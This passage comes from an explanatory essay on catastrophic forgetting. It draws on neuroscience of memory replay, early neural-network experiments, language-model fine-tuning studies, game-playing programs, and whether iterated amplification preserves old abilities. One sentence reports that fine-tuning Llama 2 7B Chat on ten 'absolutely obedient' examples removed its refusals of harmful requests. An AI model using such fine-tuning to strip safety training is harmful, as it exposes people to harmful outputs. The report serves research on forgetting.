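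Other studies place the alternation between old and new memories on a much finer timescale. *Interleaved Replay of Novel and Familiar Memory Traces During Slow-Wave Sleep*, a 2025 preprint, combines a detailed simulation with recordings from one area of mouse cortex. In deep sleep, cortical neurons switch between active and silent periods, often within a second. The recordings and the simulation suggest that hippocampal bursts near the start or end of an active period trigger the replay of new memories, while the cortex tends to replay familiar ones in the middle. An earlier simulation, *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, had predicted that new memories would be replayed early in the active period and old ones later. *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hippocampal ripple, one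 carrying recent patterns of activity and the other carrying older patterns that it gradually updates. All of these studies describe some separation between the replay of old and new memories, but they differ on where it occurs.

Yong and Zeng (2026), writing in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describe a study of the handover to the neocortex in 14 epilepsy patients, whose brain activity doctors recorded through implanted electrodes for six days. On the day the patients learned something, ripples in the hippocampus dominated. From the next day on, ripples in the cortex were more active during recall. This shift took one night, whereas retrograde amnesia suggests that the handover takes years. But the recordings can't show whether the patients would remember without the hippocampus, so the more active cortex may still need it.

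Researchers at New York University found that a group of hippocampal neurons in mice routes signals to other brain regions by changing how the neurons fire together. The same cells are active in ripples during sleep. Technology Networks' *A Neural Switchboard Keeps Memories Organized* reports that this routing may let one cortical region keep a stable map of the surroundings while two others keep learning. If so, the brain protects existing memories partly by controlling which regions receive new information, which the original theory did not emphasize.

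Replay also happens in waking animals. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* found that the joint reactivation that links separate memories occurred mostly while the animals were awake. Sleep is a convenient time to study replay, but people also have plenty of chances for it during the day, even without napping.

### Skills without a hippocampus

HM learned to trace a shape while seeing his hand only in a mirror. The task is difficult at first because movements towards the body look like movements away from it. He improved over several sessions, although he did not remember having done it before. Other patients with hippocampal damage have learned to read mirror-reversed print and to anticipate the next item in a sequence that followed complicated rules. They can also judge about as well as healthy people whether a new item belongs with a set they have studied.

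McClelland and colleagues thought these cases fit their account. A skill grows from many small changes in the circuits that carry it out, and practice supplies the repetitions, so the hippocampus has little to add. They suspected that the same principles of slow, interleaved learning also applied to the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, which lie outside the neocortex and matter for movement. Their clearest evidence was a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich. Highly repetitive hand tasks had blurred the map of the hand in sensory cortex, along with a loss of coordination called focal dystonia, and training on a varied set of exercises corrected the problem. This resembles the penguin result, although the damage spread to other uses of the same hand, and nothing suggests that it would extend to unrelated skills such as swimming.

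If skills also need replay to settle, the replay has to come from outside the hippocampus. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, looked for it in the dorsal striatum, a part of the basal ganglia. They trained mice to poke their noses into a series of ports in the right order. Patterns of striatal activity from the task recurred in sequence during sleep, and the replayed content predicted how much the mice would improve. Cashin-Garbutt (2026), in *Muscle memories*, an account from the researchers' institute, describes how two tests located the memory. Mice with damage to the dorsal striatum still moved normally and attempted the task, but lost the correct sequence. Mice with damage to the hippocampus learned as well as before, and their striatal replay continued.

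This is good evidence that a skill can consolidate without the hippocampus. But it concerns a single new sequence, so it does not show whether replay in the striatum protects an old skill while the animal learns another. Other studies complicate the division of labour. Reinhold, Iadarola and colleagues (2025), in *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, reached a different conclusion about the striatum's role when animals learn to link a sensory cue to an action. *Study Links Hippocampus to Control of Skilled Movements* (Moran) describes work in people by Katja Kornysheva and colleagues, in which the hippocampus helped to put the movements of a practised sequence in order before they began.

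Replay also occurs in the human motor cortex. In *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex*, participants repeated a sequence of four targets, and implanted electrodes recorded activity from that sequence again while they rested. Several parts of the brain can evidently replay recent activity, and the hippocampus may only be the most thoroughly studied.

### Choosing the right memory

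Another way to avoid overwriting a skill is to leave its memory alone while practising a different one. James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, developed this idea for experiments like those in which a machine pushes a person's hand to one side. They propose that people keep a separate memory for each context they have met, and continually estimate which context they are in. In simplified form, the movement a person makes is a blend,

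movement = Σ P(c) · m(c), summed over the contexts c,

where m(c) is the correction stored for context c and P(c) is the probability that c is the present context. After the movement, each memory changes in proportion to P(c) multiplied by that memory's error.

Suppose someone has learned to resist a push to the left and now meets a push to the right. If they are 95 percent sure that this is a new situation, the old memory gets only 5 percent of the weight in the update. If they are only half sure, it gets 50 percent, and the old skill suffers. Clear cues therefore protect the old skill. Ambiguous cues could also explain part of the interference between similar tasks in the last section, because the more alike two tasks are, the harder it is to tell which memory to change.

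A standard experiment shows that the old memory can survive. People practise for a long time while a machine pushes their hand in one direction, and then briefly while it pushes the opposite way, until the first correction has disappeared from their movements. The machine then guides the hand along a straight path so the person gets no information about errors. The first correction partly returns, which means the later practice did not erase it. An earlier theory, with one fast-changing and one slow-changing memory, can also explain this. Heald and colleagues therefore added two trials with the original push just before the guided movements continued. The old correction came back strongly and lasted, as their model predicted and the earlier theory did not.

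The model also offers an explanation for savings, the unusually fast relearning of a movement. The person may be recognizing an old situation and recalling an intact memory, with little new learning involved. A low score at the start would then reflect uncertainty about which memory to use. The experiments cover simple hand movements over a session or so, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism preserves a language or professional skill for thirty years.

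Complementary learning systems theory therefore explains human retention best for facts and concepts. Bahrick's Spanish students could keep their old vocabulary while learning other things because the neocortex took in new material gradually, and some of the steep early loss might be words that decayed before consolidation was complete. For an ability such as algebra, the theory explains retention of the rules and concepts better than retention of the fluent steps that practice builds. It explains much less about movement skills, whose learning survives hippocampal damage, and little about why a skill fades over months without use. Heavy practice, and a keyboard that clearly cued the right memory, probably helped the typist who returned to the machine after 25 years more than the processes the theory describes.

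## Why does training on new targets damage old abilities?

As in the penguin example, correcting one answer can spoil others that depend on the same weights. In the late 1980s, psychologists trying to model human memory with neural networks discovered how severe this damage could be.

### Adding one, then adding two

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network single-digit arithmetic. The network had 28 input units, 50 in a middle layer and 24 output units, according to Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a row of twelve, so the codes for 1 and 2 shared two active units. The network learned the sums easily when they were mixed together.

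McCloskey and Cohen then trained the network on the "ones facts", from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. After that, they trained it only on the twos facts. Murre reports that its score on the ones fell to 57 percent after one pass through the twos and to 30 percent after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the score fell to 20 percent within five passes and 1 percent after five more, and that by the fifteenth pass the network could not answer any of the ones facts correctly.

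In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same weakness in a different task. He had networks study items one after another, then tested whether they could recognize them. The networks rapidly forgot items they had learned well. They also did not steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, and sometimes got worse. Ratcliff tried several sizes and types of network, so the arithmetic result was not specific to one design.

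### Two weights are enough

A model with only two weights can show how the damage happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero. After each example, training changes every weight by

Δwᵢ = η · (t − y) · xᵢ

where t is the target, the answer the model should give, and η is the learning rate. A weight changes only if its input is not zero.

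Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1. Because the two inputs are equal, the weights rise together until they add up to 1, and training stops at (0.5, 0.5). Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. The model outputs 0.5, which is too high, so training lowers w₁ to 0. w₂ doesn't change, because x₂ is 0.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
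| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After task A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After task B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weights that solve both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning B cut the output on A from 1 to 0.5, although the weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks. The model needed to raise w₂ while lowering w₁, but only the data from task A could reveal that w₂ was too small, and the model was no longer training on it.

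Training on B before A doesn't prevent the forgetting. The starting weights already solve B, so training on B changes nothing, and training on A then moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), where B is wrong. Alternating between the tasks does reduce the error. Training on A a second time gives (0.25, 0.75), training on B a second time gives (0, 0.75), and each further pair of training steps halves the remaining error on A. The model is able to learn both tasks, but it forgets A because it finishes training on one task before starting the other.

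A small language model behaves in much the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When they mixed examples of the earlier tasks into the training, the same model could still do all four.

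Capacity can still run out. A task C with input (0, 1) and target 0 would require w₂ to be 0. Tasks B and C together would then force both weights to be 0, so the model could not also perform task A, whatever the order of training.

### What makes the damage larger

The two-weight model also gives a rule for the size of the damage. One training step on B changes the output on A by

η × (error on B) × (overlap of A and B),

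where the error is the target minus the output, and the overlap is what you get by multiplying the two inputs position by position and adding up. Here the overlap is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If B's input were (1, −1) instead, the overlap would be 1 − 1 = 0, and no amount of training on B would change the answer to A.

In a network with several layers, overlap between the patterns of activity inside the network matters most. Murre traced nearly all the interference in Ratcliff's first simulations to overlap in the middle layer. Each item usually activated about half of that layer, and two shared active units could be enough to make the network forget the earlier item almost completely. This may explain why a bigger middle layer did not help, and made things slightly worse in Murre's own simulations. With more units, two items are more likely to share some.

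The size of the error matters as much as the overlap. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of an earlier workshop, French wrote that forgetting is worst when high overlap is combined with a large error on the new answers. Tasks of intermediate similarity are therefore often the most damaging. Unrelated tasks hardly overlap, while nearly identical tasks overlap a great deal but leave little error to correct, because the old answer is already almost right. As a crude illustration, if the overlap is s and the error is 1 − s, their product is 0.09 when s is 0.1, 0.25 when s is 0.5, and 0.09 again when s is 0.9.

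The pattern does not hold when similar questions need very different answers, as with the penguin. The permutation questions can also differ only in the exponent and still have different answers. Unless X has learned that the exponent matters, a round on the higher powers combines high overlap with large errors.

The size of the update also affects how much a language model forgets. The usual way to teach a model something new is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, at many settings. They scored it on the new skill and on nine kinds of older ability, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. When the new skill was calling software tools, a lower learning rate with smaller batches of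 examples reduced the score on the new skill by about 1 point but preserved more than 9 points on the old abilities.

On chemistry questions, the settings that scored best on the new skill beat a more careful choice by 2.2 points on that skill but lost 7.1 points of older ability. An engineer who measured only the new skill would not notice the loss. On US bar exam questions, even the best compromise that Joshi and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning lost 9.9 points of older ability while gaining 23.3 on the new skill.

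In a large network, the learning rate affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. The two-weight model can't reproduce this, because a lower rate takes it to the same (0, 0.5), only more slowly. The direction in which the weights move probably matters more than the distance, as the overlap rule suggests. Joshi and colleagues measured the distance in several ways and could not use it to tell the disastrous runs from the harmless ones.

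Marek and colleagues also found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting, but that below a certain point, halving the rate only doubled the number of training steps. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on some language pairs forgot how to translate others, and that the forgetting became severe as the training set grew, up to 54 million sentence pairs.

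The last factor is spare capacity. Language models can store roughly two to four bits of information per weight, so a small model that has read a great deal of text may be nearly full. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two small models, one already trained on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight and the other on 17,000. With a penalty on changes to earlier predictions, the lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained model could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Without a large enough penalty, even models with plenty of spare capacity forgot severely.

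### How much do large language models forget?

Forgetting in commercial-scale models is usually milder than the early experiments might suggest. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 models on 12 public benchmarks before and after further training, and counted the questions that each model got right before and wrong afterwards. An average score would hide many of these losses, because a model that forgets one US president and learns another gets the same score as before.

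Counting forgetting question by question can overstate it on multiple-choice tests, because some right answers are lucky guesses. If two models guessed at random on yes-or-no questions, the first would be right and the second wrong on 25 percent of them, which would look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtracted the number of such changes expected from guessing.

After this correction, most models showed low to moderate forgetting. Raw models trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step lost some knowledge, especially about culture, but often improved considerably at mathematics and logic. Briefly training a model further when it already followed instructions changed little. Training on larger amounts of reasoning data had varied results, and models trained narrowly on code did badly. These comparisons cover one stage of training at a time, so they don't show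 what would happen if a loss of this size recurred in each of fifty rounds.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues usually saw somewhat less forgetting in larger models, and larger models also forgot less in the translation experiments. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models into small, medium and large and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. One exception was citing sources, where small models lost more. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. The larger models began with better general abilities, but at every size a high score on the new questions came with a substantial loss in other abilities.

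That last result may partly reflect the training settings. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight model gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions of the same kind and lost only 1.4 points on its older abilities. A 14-billion-weight model could also learn with little forgetting, but it forgot catastrophically when the settings were wrong.

Differences in how much of their capacity models have already used may explain some of the disagreement about how size affects forgetting. When Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes until they predicted ordinary text equally well, the larger ones forgot less. Published models rarely allow such a controlled comparison. A developer who makes a model bigger and also trains it on far more text may not leave it with more spare capacity.

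### Erased or only hidden?

A wrong answer does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code wrote the answer inside Python code, or replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option. The scoring program marked these answers wrong. Joshi and colleagues found that most losses were on tests where the model had to write something, such as code or solutions to math problems, while multiple-choice scores held up fairly well. But the two kinds of test mostly covered different abilities, so this comparison can't show whether the models had lost knowledge or only the habit of giving it in a usable form.

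Unusually fast relearning, called savings, is better evidence. In 1989 Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg repeated the arithmetic experiment and then retrained the network on the ones facts it had forgotten. Murre reports that the network relearned them faster than it learned the threes facts, which it had never been trained on.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell apart five kinds of picture, then trained it on a series of unrelated tasks with scrambled pixels. Its accuracy on the original five kinds dropped as if it had forgotten them completely. But when the researchers retrained it for one pass at different points in the series, the accuracy it recovered declined only slowly. If the original task came back every so often, the recovered accuracy even rose over time.

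French notes that later experiments with networks found forgetting that retraining did not quickly reverse. He also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, so the first lesson seemed to have left no trace. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

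Relearning is an imperfect test because it teaches the old material again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on the birthdays, home cities, universities and employers of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps on the new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

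Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. It got about 96 percent right, even after it had finished learning the new people. The retraining contained no facts about the tested people, so those facts must still have been in its weights. The model had lost the ability to use them to answer questions. They call this "spurious forgetting".

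The same pattern appears in safety training. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on just ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 percent to zero. Training it on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99 percent.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how facts can become hidden. They also used invented people, divided into two groups. Group A's home cities all came from one half of a list, and group B's came from the other half. After the model had learned both groups, they trained it on new people whose cities came from B's half. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered although nobody in group A reappeared, and then slowly declined.

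Their explanation of the collapse starts from the overlap rule. All questions about home cities look alike, so they produce partly the same activity inside the network. Early in the new training, nearly all the corrections are toward cities from B's half of the list, so they shift the internal activity for every person in the same direction, including people in group A. The network then answers with cities from B's half even for people in group A, although it still distinguishes those people from one another as well as before.

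The recovery depends on normalization, a standard part of language models that rescales the activity to a fixed size. As the shared push grows, it therefore shrinks the part of the activity that is specific to each person. This does no harm while the network's predictions about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the network has learned them individually, the push interferes with its predictions, so training removes it and the facts about group A become readable again. Meanwhile, each of these facts also accumulates small disturbances of its own, which cause the slow decline.

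Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change from the network's outputs for group A. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, while checking its recall of old ones. Recall collapsed, then recovered when the new facts were about invented people but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction of change from each block of weights brought back most of the missing facts. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

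The difference between people and products may matter for repeated distillation. A person's invented name gives no hint of a home city, but the name of a car model suggests a carmaker. For products, the shared push therefore keeps helping with the new answers, and removing it would not improve them. Palit and colleagues suggest that what helps a model generalize to new facts may also keep the old ones hidden. They tested only one pretrained model, and they tested facts rather than skills. But a distillation round is meant to teach patterns that carry over to new questions, so the forgetting it causes might resemble that in the product experiment, which further training on the new material did not repair.

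Even if X's old knowledge is only hidden at first, later rounds could erase it. If X still stores σ²(5) = 7 but answers 2, H builds that mistake into the next amplified target, and X then trains on it.

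## Does iterated amplification already rehearse old lessons?

Iterated amplification can rehearse old lessons without storing them. As long as old questions stay in the training mix, the amplified system keeps producing fresh answers to them, and X keeps learning from those answers. The 2018 experiments worked this way. The protection against forgetting came from the choice of questions, so a designer who left out the old ones would lose it.

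### Old questions in the 2018 experiments

X trains only on questions from the designer's mix, so answering H's subquestions does not change its weights. Unlike the algebra student, who practises arithmetic along the way, X gets no practice at σ²(1) by answering it for H, however often it does so. Christiano and colleagues therefore required the question distribution to cover every subquestion as well as the questions of interest. They add that the mix determines how the model divides its capacity, and that the designer would have to construct it carefully in a realistic application.

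For the permutation problem, the researchers picked one of five bands of powers at random (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) and then a power within it. Squares and cubes therefore made up 20 percent of the questions throughout training, compared with about 3 percent if they had drawn evenly from 2 to 63. Each band supplies the subquestions for the one above it, so X got the most practice per power on the answers that the higher powers depended on.

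This mix never changed, so X, unlike the network in the invented table, never trained for long on high powers alone. It therefore had little chance to forget the low ones.

The size of the problems did change. It started at permutations of 8 numbers and increased whenever X correctly predicted at least 85 percent of the answers in its dataset, up to a maximum of 64. Half of the samples had the current size, and the other half had a range of sizes from 8 upwards. In the main test, a third of the problems had size 8, so X could not have done well if it had forgotten the small ones. But this doesn't prove that the easier samples prevented forgetting, because the researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which also needed a gradual increase in size, and not with a version of amplification that dropped the easier problems.

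X trained on each question-answer pair about ten times before the pair left the dataset. The risk of forgetting is limited because only a particular permutation disappears, and new permutations with the same kind of question replace it. Dropping pairs also removes mistakes. Early in training, X gives H nearly random subanswers, so many targets for high powers are wrong, and X would keep training on them if the dataset were permanent. But good answers are dropped too, so if X loses an ability that H relies on, the new targets will be worse than the ones they replace.

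The permutation problem limits this danger because H can work out squares and cubes from lookups that are always correct. Those targets would stay correct even if X forgot everything, so X could relearn the lowest band and then each higher band in turn. Few questions about a transit system have such a reliable starting point.

Repeating the same examples may carry its own risk. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that a language model trained on repeated solutions to mathematics problems lost an extra 13.1 points when it later trained on other material. When the model's own earlier training texts made up 6.25 percent of each later batch, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The large effect appeared when training reshaped a skill the model already had. When the model learned an unfamiliar procedure, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, repetition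 mainly impaired learning. Using each pair ten times is therefore probably safe while training still includes similar questions, but riskier once it doesn't.

The copies of X that helped H did not run on the very latest weights. They used Polyak averaging, a running average of the weights over about 1,000 batches of training examples. In a common form of this method, each batch updates the average as follows:

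average = 0.999 · (old average) + 0.001 · (current weights)

If a weight jumped to a new value and stayed there, the average would cover about 10 percent of the distance after 100 batches, 63 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000. A brief lapse in X therefore hardly affects the targets, and training on those targets can help X recover, but a lasting loss eventually affects the targets too. Christiano and colleagues used averaging because early experiments suggested that it made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

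### How game-playing programs keep old games

Iterated amplification closely resembles expert iteration, a method for learning board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* to teach a neural network Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The network is trained on the moves of a tree search, a program that explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. The network learns to choose the same moves without searching, and then guides the next search towards promising moves. Unlike amplification, expert iteration has an outside score, because the rules of the game determine who wins.

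Anthony and colleagues reinitialised the network's weights before each retraining. The new network therefore could not inherit anything from the previous one's weights, and earlier learning reached it only through the training data. They compared three ways of managing that data:

| Version | New moves per iteration | What happened to old moves |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 243,000 | Discarded every time |
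| Buffer | 24,300 | Kept until 243,000 newer moves had replaced them |
| Growing dataset | 10 percent of the existing dataset | Kept permanently |

Both versions that reused old moves did substantially better than the batch version. One reason is that they needed fewer new moves before each improvement of the search, so the result doesn't measure the value of old data alone. The growing dataset was marginally stronger than the buffer, which suggests that the oldest moves were still somewhat useful. But old moves become a smaller share of the dataset as it grows. If it grows 10 percent per iteration, today's moves will make up 39 percent of it after ten iterations and less than 1 percent after fifty.

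AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go without human games, kept training the same network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that each training batch drew evenly from the program's latest 500,000 games against itself. Each iteration added 25,000 games, so a game stayed available for training for 20 iterations. A new version of the network could generate games only if it beat the best earlier version in more than 55 percent of 400 test games. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly over three days and 4.9 million games, and the researchers saw no catastrophic forgetting.

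Programs that learn from self-play often forget, and the window may not be the main reason this training was so stable. In an online question-and-answer session with gwern and Anthony, Silver credited the search, which greatly improves on the network's moves before the network learns from them. Anthony pointed out that only 5 percent of the window changed in each iteration, but said that expert iteration had also been stable when his team rebuilt the whole dataset every time.

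Anthony, too, thought that the search prevented forgetting. A network may forget positions it no longer visits, but the search keeps exploring plausible moves. An opponent who tries to steer the game into those positions will usually have to play a move to which the search has already found a strong reply. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, objected that the AlphaGo Zero team had not published an experiment comparing training with and without search. Gwern also doubted that the 55 percent rule could explain the stability, because a network might gradually get worse in ways the test games missed.

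If Anthony is right, amplification needs help strong enough to recover what X has lost. A tree search uses the rules of the game and can often find a good move even with a poor network. H has no comparable source of correct answers for most questions people care about.

Later programs let the window grow. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives the formula for KataGo, another Go program. Its window starts at 250,000 training samples and grows to about 475,000 once the program has produced one million samples, and to about 7.7 million once it has produced 100 million. The window therefore covers a shrinking share of the program's history even as it grows. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a similar window that grows from 600,000 positions towards 20 million. Starting small quickly removes weak early play, and growing later preserves variety. The chess program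 trains on four samples from the window for each new position it adds, while the 2018 experiments used each pair about ten times.

These windows store old answers along with old positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, a method that stores positions and starts some new games from them, so the current search works out the moves again. This is closer to iterated amplification, where an old kind of question gets a new answer. But Go-Exploit was meant to make learning more efficient.

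### Tasks that keep coming back

Old lessons may not need to be repeated in every round. Lesort and colleagues trained networks on series of up to 1,000 picture-sorting tasks and regularly tested the networks on every kind of picture in the collection. Each task used only a few kinds, chosen at random. With ten kinds and two per task, for example, each kind came back about once every five tasks.

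During the first few tasks, the networks seemed to retain only what they had just learned, but their overall accuracy rose over hundreds of tasks. On handwritten digits, most versions eventually matched a network trained on all the digits mixed together.

The interval between repetitions mattered a great deal. In one experiment with 100 kinds of picture, some kinds appeared far more often than others. These are the average accuracies over the last 100 tasks:

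| How often a kind appeared | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 tasks | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| Once in 10 to 100 tasks | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 tasks | 0.2% | 1.6% |

For comparison, a network trained on all 100 kinds mixed together scored about 40 percent in a related experiment. The networks therefore did well on the most frequent kinds and retained almost nothing about the rarest. Extra width helped most with the kinds in between.

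During each task, Lesort and colleagues also froze the output units for kinds of picture that the task did not include. This consistently helped, but a language model uses the same vocabulary for old and new answers, so they are harder to separate. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023) likewise found that random repetition can be enough to build up knowledge over a long series, although replaying stored examples generally worked better.

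These experiments support the idea that X can keep old abilities if the questions return often enough. However, their problem was easier than amplification's in one respect. The correct answers never changed, so a picture of a bicycle had the same label in task 900 as in task 1. In amplification, X helps to produce the answers, so an answer can get worse by the time its question returns.

### Where the protection runs out

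The 2018 experiments trained a separate model for each problem. A general model might train on arithmetic for ten rounds and then on law for the next ten. If the law rounds included no arithmetic questions, nothing in the method would prevent the model from forgetting the arithmetic it had learned.

Rehearsing every old subject also becomes harder as subjects accumulate. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a language model six sets of facts in turn and mixed sentences from the earlier sets into each new one. Each of the 500 earlier sentences appeared about twelve times while the model learned the second set, but by the sixth set there were 2,500 earlier sentences, and each appeared only about twice.

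Old subquestions can disappear even when the subject stays the same. Once X can answer σ³¹ directly, H needs only powers of about that size to produce σ⁶³ and never asks for σ³. A designer who built the question mix from H's latest subquestions would stop training X on σ³. X could still answer σ³¹ for a while, but if it later lost the ability to compute σ⁷, H would need σ³ to teach it again.

Repetition also cannot add capacity to a network that has none left. When Marek and colleagues strongly protected models against forgetting, some of the small or heavily trained ones could not learn Spanish to the target level even after 100 passes through the data.

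Asking an old question again also helps only if the amplified system can still answer it better than X alone. Suppose an expert contributed an idea in round 3 and has since left, or the model had a document in that round that later rounds lack. The amplified system can now use only what X remembers of the idea or document. A new target would then be no better than X's own answer, so training on it could not restore a forgotten detail, though training on a stored copy of the old answer could.

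### Three kinds of loss that look alike

A wrong answer in a late round need not be a case of forgetting. X may have copied its teacher badly in the first place, or the teacher's answers may have changed. Take the question σ⁴(1), whose correct answer is 7, and suppose that X answers 2 after round 3:

| | Target in round 2 | X after round 2 | Target in round 3 | X after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
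| Forgetting | 7 | 7 | None | 2 |
| Imperfect imitation | 7 | 2 | None | 2 |
| Drift in the target | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Forgetting is usually measured as a drop from X's best earlier score. This measure does not detect imperfect imitation, because X never reached the teacher's higher score. It also counts drift as forgetting, even when X has copied its latest teacher perfectly.

Imperfect imitation can still greatly reduce accuracy over many levels. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the system it was imitating. Suppose that X reproduces 98 percent of the right targets in every band, that each target above the lowest band needs two right subanswers, and that errors are independent. X's accuracy in the five bands would be 98, 94, 87, 74 and 53 percent, even without forgetting. In practice, X can keep training on the lower bands and correct some of its errors there before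 the higher bands depend on those answers.

More training on the current questions improves imitation, but it can also increase forgetting of earlier ones. Lesort and colleagues similarly found that more passes through each task raised overall accuracy up to a point, after which forgetting outweighed the gains.

Drift can start with X's subanswers or with the way H combines them. In the 2018 work, the targets mostly came from a second network that learned to imitate H, because this required far fewer calls to H (7,000 were enough for the permutation problem). The second network had to keep learning as X's subanswers changed, so it too could alter the targets or forget how H had handled earlier cases.

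Model collapse is an extreme form of drift in which models get worse as they train on data that earlier models generated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from catastrophic forgetting. Repeated distillation could cause both, since it changes the questions and trains X on answers that X helped to produce.

A change in the targets can also be an improvement. AlphaGo Zero favoured different corner sequences at different stages of its training, and it later dropped a common human sequence for a variation. Someone who tested it on its earlier choices would have recorded this as forgetting. Researchers can avoid this confusion by testing both X and the amplified system after every round on questions with known answers.

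### What would be left after 50 rounds?

Suppose that in each round X loses 2 percent of what it still knows from round 1, and nothing brings it back. After n rounds it keeps 0.98ⁿ of that knowledge, which is about 36 percent after 50 rounds. Now suppose that old questions stay in the mix and that each round also restores 10 percent of whatever is missing. If K is the share that X knows, then

K after the round = K − 0.02 · K + 0.10 · (1 − K).

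K stops falling when the loss equals the gain, at 0.10 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 83 percent. These rates are hypothetical.

| Rounds | Loss only | Loss and relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 88% |
| 20 | 67% | 85% |
| 50 | 36% | 83% |
| 100 | 13% | 83% |

After ten rounds the two cases differ by only six points, so a short experiment could easily fail to tell them apart. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with real networks. As the networks learned a series of tasks, forgetting of the first task rose quickly at first and then levelled off, approximately following

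forgetting after task t = F · (1 − e^(−(t − 1)/τ)),

where F is the eventual ceiling and τ determines how quickly forgetting approaches it. Both columns of the table follow curves of this shape, with ceilings of 100 and 17 percent. Some series of tasks caused similar forgetting at first but very different amounts later. When the tasks were similar, forgetting rose quickly and levelled off, and when they were dissimilar it built up slowly.

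The calculation so far assumes the targets stay correct. In the permutation problem, a target above the lowest band needs two correct answers from the band below. Suppose errors in those two answers are independent and a wrong target restores nothing. The lowest band still settles at 83 percent, because H can always answer it correctly. Two answers from that band are both right 69 percent of the time, so the next band regains only 6.9 percent of its missing knowledge per round and settles at 78 percent. The remaining three settle at 75, 74 and 73 percent, and any further bands would level off at about 72 percent.

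If the loss is 3 percent per round instead of 2, the five bands settle at 77, 66, 59, 54 and 49 percent, and further bands would keep falling towards zero. In this example, that happens whenever the loss is above 2.5 percent, a quarter of the relearning rate. A real system could do better if X learned one rule that worked for every power. It could also do worse, because a wrong target fails to restore the right answer and also teaches X the mistake.

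## Would rehearsal keep understanding across many rounds?

Rehearsal protects an old ability by mixing old examples, or substitutes for them, into the new training data. In the two-weight model, training on batches that contain both tasks can settle only at the weights (0, 1), because the weights keep being corrected until both answers are right. By a language model's hundredth round, there is far more to rehearse, and some of the old examples may be missing or wrong.

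### Three sources of old examples

In the simplest rehearsal method, the designer saves some question-answer pairs from each round and draws part of every later batch from them.

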